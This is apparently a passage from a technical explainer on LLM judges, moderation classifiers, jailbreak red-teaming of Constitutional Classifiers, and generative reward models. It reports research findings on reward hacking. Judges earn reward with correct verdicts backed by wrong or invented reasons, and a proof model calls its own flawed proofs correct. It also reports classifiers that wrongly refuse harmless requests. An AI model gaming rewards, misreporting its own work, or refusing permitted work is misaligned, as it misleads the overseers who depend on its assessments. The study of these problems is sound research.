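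### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. If people make mistakes too, their labels have the same kind of bias as the judge's. Choi and colleagues work out the consequences in theory, though they don't test them on real graders. If people accept a share s of correct answers and a share α of wrong ones, they accept

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

of all answers. People who make mistakes 5 percent of the time in each direction would put a model that is right 90 percent of the time at 86 percent.

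The same mistakes distort the judge's calibration. Suppose a perfect judge grades this model's answers, and the shop calibrates it against those people's grades. Of 1,000 answers, people reject 95 of the 100 wrong ones and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 correct ones. The judge correctly accepts those 45, but the calibration counts them as errors by the judge. Its measured specificity is therefore 95/140, or 68 percent, instead of 100 percent. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then lower the judge's score from 90 percent, which is accurate, to 86 percent, the share of answers that people accepted.

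If the shop knows how often its graders are wrong, it can correct their labels with the same formula and then calibrate the judge. To estimate how often they are wrong, it needs a smaller set of answers with more reliable labels, for example because several experts discussed each one. That set is only a sample, so it adds uncertainty that the shop can't remove by having its usual graders label more answers. With only one label per answer and no information about the graders' reliability, the shop generally can't determine the true accuracy.

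Correcting the judge's calibration also assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently. Often they don't, because both accept some of the same wrong answers, as they might have accepted the $295 total. If a second person reviews only the cases where the shop's employee and the judge disagree, the shop will never find these shared mistakes, so that person should also review some cases where the two agree.

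The shop can settle most refund disputes by looking up the policy and the purchase date. It is harder to judge whether a refusal was tactful, because there may be no correct answer beyond what customers think of it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the quantity to estimate in such cases may be the distribution of people's opinions. The shop would then report, for example, that 70 percent of graders found a reply tactful, without treating the other 30 percent as wrong.

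## Moderation models

A developer can correct an average score for a judge's mistakes, but the correction doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. The corrected average is enough to compare two versions of an assistant, but it doesn't help a customer whose message the judge has blocked.

Moderation means judging messages against a written policy while a service is running, as the shop's filter for threats and private addresses does. Unlike the judge that grades transcripts, a moderation model has about a second to judge each message, and nearly all the messages are harmless. Every mistake also affects somebody, either by refusing a customer for no reason or by letting a stranger learn where another customer lives.

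### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 95 percent of the harmful messages and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 9 percent of the messages it flags are harmful. The table compares this filter, on 100,000 messages, with one that flags only 0.1 percent of harmless messages.

| | 1% of harmless messages flagged | 0.1% of harmless messages flagged |
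|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 999 of 99,900 | about 100 of 99,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 49% |

In general, if π is the share of messages that are harmful, s is the sensitivity and f is the share of harmless messages flagged, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

A flag from the first filter multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 95, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so only 8.7 percent of flagged messages are harmful. Catching every harmful message would raise this precision only to 9.1 percent, so nearly all the possible improvement would come from lowering the false positive rate, f.

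Real harmful messages can be rarer still. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04 percent of a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models and threatening hate in 0.017 percent. Fewer than 4 percent of the first filter's flags would be right at the self-harm rate, and fewer than 2 percent at the rate for threatening hate.

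The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, since a filter that never flags anything is right 99.9 percent of the time in the example. Markov and colleagues had the same difficulty when they audited their human labelers, who could agree with an auditor on almost every message just because nearly all were harmless. They therefore audited messages that the labelers had marked as violations or that the model rated as probable violations.

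Wrong flags also add up over a conversation. If the filter flags 1 percent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a conversation with 20 harmless messages has an 18 percent chance of at least one wrong flag.

Whether 9 percent precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged message. With 1,000 messages a day, the shop would get about 11 flags, and its employee could read them all. A chatbot with 100 million messages a day would get more than a million flags, so a program would have to decide most of them.

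### Classifiers trained on labeled messages

Markov and colleagues built a small GPT model that returned a score for each of eight categories, such as violence or self-harm. It learned from labeled examples, and the hard part was finding enough harmful ones. Someone labeling random messages would read about 2,500 to find one that involved self-harm.

The team instead had the current version of the model score a large batch of real messages. It then sent labelers a mix of random messages, high-scoring messages, and messages with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In an experiment, about 40 percent of the messages chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample.

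For categories with almost no examples, the team had GPT-3 write the first ones from templates that specified details such as the narrator and the type of text. Generated examples also helped with a fault in an early version of the model, which confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful, probably because groups often targeted by hate appear in so many hateful training examples. The team filled insulting templates, such as "[subject] is selfish," with either a group of people or an object such as "black blanket." Only the sentences about groups were labeled hateful, so the model had to learn that neither an insult nor the mention of a group is hateful by itself.

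Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the classifier's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and sensitivity over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. Adding 60,000 labeled messages from real traffic then raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the curated examples raised the score only from 0.063 to 0.086, and the real messages then raised it to 0.621. Markov and colleagues also tried adding many generated examples labeled only by what the prompt had asked for, and this made the classifier worse.

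A classifier like this has a policy fixed in training. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta took a step toward a changeable policy by putting it in the model's prompt as a numbered list of forbidden categories. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on about three quarters of a dataset of 13,997 labeled prompts and responses. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories violated, and the probability of the first word serves as a score.

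Llama Guard classifies user messages and assistant replies separately. For example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but an assistant's reply telling the user to steal one from a zoo is unsafe.

A model trained on one policy could easily learn to ignore the list of categories in its prompt. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list in some harmful examples and changed the label to "safe." The model could then adapt to other policies fairly well. On OpenAI's moderation test, it scored 0.847 when given OpenAI's categories and 0.872 when also given two to four examples of each. OpenAI's service scored 0.856.

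Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts, but about half of the prompts in Meta's dataset were harmless. In live service, nearly all prompts are harmless, so the same model would have much lower precision.

### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a reasoning model that takes a policy and a message, works through the policy in writing and gives a verdict. If the shop decides that replies must not reveal phone numbers either, it can add a sentence to the policy. An ordinary classifier isn't given the policy and learns it from labeled examples, so the shop would have to collect new examples and retrain it.

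OpenAI had already used the approach internally, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When launching a new model, OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it after learning what the risks are in practice.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies to each message and got credit only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3 percent of messages, Safety Reasoner on 52.2 percent and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking on 43.2 percent. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these figures. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would get all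 five right only 47 percent of the time. Still, the best model made at least one mistake on nearly half the messages, even though the policies were OpenAI's own.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total compute. To use less compute and time, OpenAI has small, fast classifiers pick out messages on sensitive subjects and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. Sometimes the user starts to receive the reply while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and the system intervenes if it finds a problem.

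The written reasoning can help a developer find an ambiguous sentence in a policy. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so the shop should also check the verdicts against messages its employee has labeled.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

A third design keeps the written policy but uses it to generate training examples, so that a fast classifier can learn it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They call the policy a constitution, a word that Anthropic also uses for the principles in one of its training methods. The system is built in several steps:

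1. People write the constitution, which lists both forbidden and permitted categories. One forbidden category is purifying restricted chemicals, and one permitted category is explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Other programs and models translate and reword the examples, and write new ones that imitate attempts to get around the safeguards.
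4. The developers add ordinary harmless requests and replies from human contractors.
5. They fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify replies.

This is reverse construction again, because the generator receives the label before it writes the text. The classifier therefore learns the rules as the generator applies them. If the generator writes only easy examples of permitted chemistry, the classifier may learn to block anything that mentions a dangerous substance. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open model built in a similar way, addresses this by generating harmless examples that share a harmful prompt's topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. Its constitution lists legitimate contexts to protect, including journalism and support for victims.

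This worked, even though generated examples labeled by prompt had made OpenAI's classifier worse in 2022, because generators had improved a great deal since GPT-3 and Sharma and colleagues filtered the output. OpenAI's team also already had plenty of good human labels, so adding worse ones could lower the quality of its training data.

Users see a reply as the model writes it, so the classifier for replies has to work on incomplete text. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

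#### Two versions with different results

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets harmful answers to nearly all questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. A model graded the answers, and Sharma and colleagues think the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the classifiers.

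But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for use in a product. A later version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95 percent of automated attacks, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14 percent. It raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. Larger general-purpose models that were only prompted to act as filters cost more, refused more harmless conversations and stopped fewer attacks.

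The 0.38 figure comes from 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. It was also measured on a different system from the one people spent thousands of hours attacking. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the rate of wrongful refusals was about 1.74 percent.

### A cheap first stage

Most of the cost comes from running a second language model on every message. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, largely avoid this by using numbers that the protected model computes anyway. As a model writes, each of its layers produces activations, the internal values from which it works out the next word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

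p = σ(W·ψ + b).

Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In an example with an open model, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion calculations.

The probe is hard to train because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two replies may begin identically before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent probability of harm on the shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token t in proportion to exp(z_t/τ), where z_t is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. The harmless beginning has a low score and hardly counts, while a confident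 false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply counts heavily. This matches live use, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

The probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a separate classifier that reads the request and the reply together. The final score weights the two models' scores almost equally. This works better than two separate classifiers, apparently because the mistakes of the probe and the classifier differ more. Fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges end in a refusal, so the probe can often escalate exchanges wrongly without users noticing.

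The researchers compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

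(Costs are relative to the first design.)

The clearest result in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is the saving in cost, with the final system costing roughly 1 percent as much as running the model. The paper also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 percent comes from the old study. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073 percent, so the reduction on the same kind of traffic was about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

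The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. The people attacking the four designs also had different target models and, in some cases, different questions.

The 0.05 percent includes any correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on wrongful refusals. It does not measure how many harmful exchanges got through.

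### Where to set the threshold

All these classifiers return a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system blocks a message. If B is the cost of blocking a harmless message and M the cost of missing a harmful one, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above

B / (B + M).

If a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 33 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The filter with 9 percent precision is worth using, even if it blocks everything it flags, as long as a miss is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a wrongful block. Missing instructions for a nerve agent is probably that bad, but missing a rude remark probably isn't.

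The formula needs true probabilities, which classifiers rarely provide. Suppose a classifier was trained on examples of which half were harmful, and it gives a message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that the message is harmful. In traffic where 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, the odds are closer to 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1 percent. A developer should therefore choose the threshold using realistic traffic.

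Nobody can say exactly how much worse a miss is than a wrongful refusal. Sharma and colleagues avoided the question by limiting wrongful refusals first. They allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on one set of harmless multi-turn conversations, and set looser limits for two other sets. Among the thresholds that met these limits, they chose the ones that caught the most attacks.

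A wrongful refusal harms the user, such as a student with a homework question, while a missed threat harms a victim who may never have used the service. The company that sets the threshold suffers only part of the harm from either error, for example when it loses a customer or appears in the news.

The shop could hold a flagged reply until its employee has read it, rather than refusing outright, so a false alarm would only delay the customer's answer. It would still want to block a reply containing another customer's address immediately, since it can't take back the address once it's sent.

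### Unequal error rates

The average rate of wrongful refusals can be low even if some people are refused often. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions. If 5 percent of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on them, an average increase of 0.38 points would mean an increase of 7.6 points in those conversations. The later probe, used alone, also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

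Markov and colleagues found that their system could raise a text's hate score because it contained the word "gay," and its sexual score because it contained "her." The system may then block people who write about their own lives, under a policy meant to protect them. Balanced generated examples reduced the problem but did not remove it.

About 95 percent of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 system were in English, and its performance in other languages had not been rigorously tested. All of Llama Guard's fine-tuning data was in English. Translating generated examples, as Sharma and colleagues did, is an easy way to cover more languages, but translated English doesn't contain the slang and insults that native speakers use.

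A moderation model that reads a policy must also understand the message it is judging. On exam questions translated into 14 languages, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85.3 percent in Spanish and 60.2 percent in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI notes that this tests the model as a chatbot and doesn't directly measure moderation, but a model that understands Yoruba less well probably also moderates it less well.

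Labels for text written in a dialect may be wrong. A word can be an insult in one community and a friendly greeting in another, and a labeler who knows only the first meaning will mark the greeting as abuse. Training on more of these labels makes the classifier repeat the mistake more consistently. Labels from people who speak the dialect are a better remedy.

Measuring wrongful flags is fairly easy because harmless messages are plentiful. To distinguish a wrongful-flag rate of 1 percent in one group from 2 percent in another, a developer needs about 2,300 harmless messages from each. Measuring missed harm is much harder. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, 2,300 random messages will contain two or three harmful ones, so the developer has to search for more or generate them. For a language with few speakers and no good generator, the developer may be unable to estimate missed harm reliably.

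### Filters that hold up a release

Inadequate moderation models can now delay the release of a company's main product. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

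Anthropic could block more misuse immediately by lowering its thresholds, but it could end up refusing a large share of traffic, as the prototype that refused 44 percent did. A more capable model can give more dangerous help, which makes a miss worse. If a miss becomes 199 times as bad as a wrongful refusal instead of 99 times, the best threshold falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the same classifier will refuse more harmless requests. To avoid that, the company needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

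## Generative reward models

When a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, its verdicts change the assistant's weights and therefore all its later replies, whereas a moderation model's verdict decides what happens to only one message. Training requires each verdict as a number. The two main ways to get one are to train a judge to compute it directly and to have a judge write a verdict from which a program reads the number.

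### Scores from comparisons

A scalar reward model computes the number directly. It is a language model whose last layer returns a single score instead of the next word. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which a person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that someone prefers A is

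P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 73 percent. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so the model's weights change more when the person chose the response with the lower score.

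The percentage depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73 percent, so the shop can't tell from a score whether a reply is good enough to send.

### Preferences from a model

Training on people's choices in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its main expense is paying people to choose. In 2022, Constitutional AI replaced many of their choices with a model's. The model criticized and revised answers according to a written list of principles, and the developers trained on the revised versions. A model then chose which of two answers followed the principles better, and the developers used those choices to train a reward model. This second step became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Synthetic Data*, a book chapter summary from the publisher Manning, describes Constitutional AI as the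 earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

Manning also gives the rule of thumb that human preference labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. More data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. Suppose everyone would prefer reply A after careful reading, but raters in a hurry pick the wrong reply 25 percent of the time at random. The best fit to their choices is a score difference of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, so A still gets the higher score. Now suppose an AI labeler is wrong only 10 percent of the time overall, but is always wrong when a short correct reply competes with a long, rambling one. The reward model will learn to prefer rambling replies in those cases, and more labels from the same labeler will only reinforce that preference.

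Human raters have biases too, and a hurried one may favor longer responses. Manning recommends sending hard or sensitive comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

Another way to avoid labeling errors is to choose the label first, the same reverse construction that developers use for tests. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a model write one answer and then a second that was deliberately better or worse on listed qualities, such as accuracy and coverage. In one example, the model summarized a post about parents whose car broke down. They had called roadside assistance before a police officer sent for a different tow truck. The worse summary left out their call, which was the reason for the post's complaint.

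The RMBoost paper trained four scalar reward models on three datasets, for 12 comparisons. Training on generated pairs alone was always worse than training on human-labeled ones. Adding RMBoost pairs to the human data improved accuracy in all 12 cases, while adding ordinary RLAIF pairs lowered it in all 12. With the smallest Gemini model and a question-answering dataset, for example, accuracy was 63.7 percent with human data, 68.0 percent with RMBoost pairs added and 61.3 percent with RLAIF pairs added. The labeling models were PaLM 2-L and, in a smaller test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current model would make fewer labeling errors, so the harm from RLAIF may be smaller today.

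### Verdicts written as text

A generative reward model is an LLM judge whose written verdicts serve as reward. Developers often train the judge specifically for this purpose.

The simplest stays close to a scalar model. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) asks a model whether a solution is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score:

r(x, y) = p("Yes" | x, y, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?").

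The score is the probability of "Yes," so it can distinguish a solution that gets 0.95 from one that gets 0.55, even though the judge's answer to both may be "Yes." The developer can also train this judge by ordinary next-word prediction, without adding a new layer and training it from scratch.

The judge can also reason before it answers. It might work out the refund deadline, compare both replies with it, and then name the better one. This takes hundreds of tokens instead of one, but it lets the judge do more computation than fits in a single step.

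Because sampled reasoning varies, the developer can run the judge several times and take a vote. Five independent verdicts, each 70 percent accurate, give the right majority with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Repeated verdicts from one judge aren't independent, because some comparisons are hard for it every time. Suppose the judge is right 95 percent of the time on half the comparisons and 45 percent of the time on the other half, for an average of 70 percent. A majority vote of five verdicts is almost always right on the easy half, but on the hard half it is right only 41 percent of the time, less often than a single verdict. The average after voting is still about 70 percent, so the four extra verdicts don't help overall.

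Measured gains fall between these extremes. In *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), using five votes instead of one raised a judge's average score from 66.7 to 69.0 percent. If every task had been a choice between two answers and the errors had been independent, the score would have risen to about 79 percent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested voting with DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion weights that scores each answer from 1 to 10. They added up the scores from several runs, which makes ties rarer. A single sampled run averaged 67.9 across the benchmarks. Combining 8 runs raised the average to 70.6, and combining 32 raised it to 71.0. But one run without random sampling averaged 69.9. Much of the gain from voting therefore only made up for the points lost to random sampling, which voting requires.

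Removing bad verdicts before the vote helped more. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of the judge's critiques had led to correct verdicts. Counting only the 16 critiques it rated highest, out of 32, raised the score to 72.8.

Voting doesn't help a scalar model, which returns the same number every time. It also did little for a hybrid that writes a critique and then computes a number from it, because the numbers barely changed between runs even though the critiques varied a lot.

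### Training the judge

A developer can train a generative judge without any human comparisons. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), the process starts from requests that people had sent to a chatbot:

1. A model answers the request.
2. It then writes a similar but different request and answers that one well. This second answer is a bad answer to the original request.
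3. The judge compares the two answers up to 15 times, with written reasoning.
4. A program keeps one judgment that picked the right answer, or drops the pair if there is none.
5. The developers fine-tune the judge on the judgments they kept and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the improved version.

If a customer asks how to return an unopened kettle, the bad answer might clearly explain how to exchange a faulty one. That answer is fluent and polite, so the judge has to detect that it answers the wrong question.

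After five rounds, Llama-3-70B-Instruct improved from 75.4 to 88.3 percent on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models. Training the same model on about 10,000 human-labeled comparisons gave 85.6 percent. On MT-Bench, however, the five-round model's agreement with people rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 percent. The small gain would make sense if the judge mainly learned to spot answers that miss the point. Two chatbots' answers to an MT-Bench question usually both address it, and which one is better depends on things the judge can't learn from its training pairs.

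Researchers first trained judges to imitate good judgments, and soon began using reinforcement learning. A program can easily check whether a judge picked the poem that people preferred, even though nobody can write one that checks whether a poem is good. Judging therefore has a checkable answer even when the original task doesn't, so the judge can learn by trial and error.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM with a reward of 1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The model writes its own principles for each request before scoring, and removing this step lowered its benchmark score from 69.9 to 67.5. The first stage of training used rejection sampling and also left out comparisons that the model got right every time. For hard comparisons, they tried telling the model which answer was best and having it write a judgment to match, but it sometimes skipped most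 of the critique because it already had the answer.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly trained judges on both math-like and open-ended requests. The judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answer for comparison, and recheck an answer before deciding. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that sorting requests by type, starting from good examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning were all necessary.

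### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

All these methods reward a judge for its verdict, regardless of its reasons. With two answers to choose from, a judge that guesses is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with people's and found that the critiques were flawed in 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44 percent of those from a small version of RM-R1. On math problems, where a lucky guess is rare, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

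*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone writes that they froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and tells them to practice more. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but for the wrong reason, which is that it has bullets. The mistake does no harm on this pair, but an assistant trained with this judge by reinforcement learning would learn to write bulleted lists.

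Two judges with similar accuracy can therefore have very different effects on the models they are used to train. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B judged about 75 and 74 percent of the pairs correctly in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. But 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's. When Lai and colleagues used each to train a smaller model, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

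Reinforcement learning on verdicts can make the problem worse. Two research teams measured this and tried rewarding the judge's reasons as well. Lai and colleagues gave a reward only if the verdict was right and another model found that the judge's explanation matched a reference explanation. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke people's explanations into separate points, scored the judge by checking which ones it had also made, and set the score to 0 if the verdict was wrong.

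| On HelpSteer3 data | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Align*, Qwen3-14B: accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| *R-Align*, Qwen3-14B: correct verdicts with wrong reasons | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*: share of people's points that the judge made | 25% | 21% | 37% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rewarding only verdicts had taught the judge to pick a winner and praise it. The share of its points that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Rewarding the reasons too cut this share to below 0.1 percent and improved the verdicts. For their larger judge, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 87.1 percent on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 percent on JudgeBench.

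Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the judge's verdicts then contradicted its own reasoning.

The most useful evidence is how well the assistant performs after training with each judge. Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model that initially averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks. It reached 59.1 with the original Qwen3-14B as judge, 59.4 with the version rewarded for verdicts, and 61.7 with the version rewarded for reasons too. Rewarding the judge for verdicts alone therefore added only 0.3 points. Across the judges they compared, the trained models' results correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with accuracy on the three judge benchmarks, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons. The difference is large, but it rests on a handful of judges, several of them variants of the same two models.

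The percentages of wrong reasons are probably too high. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations in *R-Align*, in some cases by combining people's comments, and also decided whether the judges' explanations matched. A judge with a different but valid reason would count as wrong. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely fail the test, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so for only 12 percent of its correct verdicts. (Gemini 3 Pro's own rate of 6 percent means less, since it wrote the references.)

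Human explanations avoid this circularity but are expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a strong model could judge critiques without them, using 49 critiques that they had labeled by hand. GPT-5-mini was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, but 86 percent of the time when it compared each critique's main points with a person's. The researchers then trained another model to predict the results of such comparisons, so that they could reward good critiques on data without human explanations.

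The experiments suggest that judges that learn to give better reasons also give better verdicts and are more useful for training models. They don't prove that a judge's written reasons cause its verdict, since a model can decide first and justify the decision afterward.

### Rubrics as rewards

If the reasons matter, the developer can also specify them in advance, in a rubric. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted average,

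R = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ,

where cₖ is 1 if the reply meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. The shop might give a weight of 3 to the correct deadline and 1 each to explaining the decision and staying polite. A curt reply with the right deadline and no explanation gets 0.6. A polite, well-explained reply with the wrong deadline gets 0.4, which is still a reward for misinforming a customer. Manning distinguishes hard rules from graded principles, and the shop could make the deadline a hard rule, so that a reply that breaks it gets nothing.

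Developers use this approach in fields such as scientific reasoning and creative writing, where there is no single answer to check. Writing a rubric for every request takes a lot of work, so Manning suggests starting with one rubric for the whole field. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes criteria that come from people, another model or the reward model itself, as in DeepSeek-GRM. According to the survey, a model in training may exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

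Principles that a model writes for itself aren't always useful. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own principles before judging, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons went from 76.1 to 75.9 percent. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct verdicts raised accuracy to 77.8 percent, but that selection used the right answers, so some improvement was likely.

More criteria aren't always better, either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained one judge to consider many criteria and another to solve the problem itself and then check a few criteria against its solution. After fine-tuning, considering many criteria raised accuracy on questions of preference from 68.2 to 69.3 percent but lowered it on questions of correctness from 72.2 to 70.2 percent. Solving the problem first lowered accuracy on preference to 65.9 percent and raised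 it on correctness to 72.8 percent. A judge trained to use the first method for preference and the second for correctness did better than either of the other two.

After reinforcement learning, the two specialized judges were equally good on preference, at 71.0 percent, but the one that solved problems first was still 6 points ahead on correctness. A developer who can use only one method should probably have the judge solve the problem first.

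### A verifier of proofs, and a verifier of the verifier

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but a program can't easily check one written in ordinary language. Rewarding a correct final number doesn't help, since many proofs have none. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a generative reward model to check such proofs. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, or 0 if it has a fatal error.

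A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A verifier was then trained to match those scores, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. As with other generative judges, the verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws.

To close it, the researchers had mathematicians grade the verifier's lists of flaws too, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's grade was both part of the reward and the measure of improvement, some of the gain may only reflect the meta-verifier's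 biases.

The verifier's score then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own proof, this model tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So the researchers rewarded honest self-assessment:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (meta-verifier's grade).

With a perfect grade from the meta-verifier, the possible rewards include these:

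| Proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

Admitting a failure is always better than hiding it but never as good as a correct proof, so the best strategy is to look for flaws and fix them before answering.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the mathematicians took longer to label the proofs. The researchers automated this labeling too. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training,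 this procedure completely replaced human labeling.

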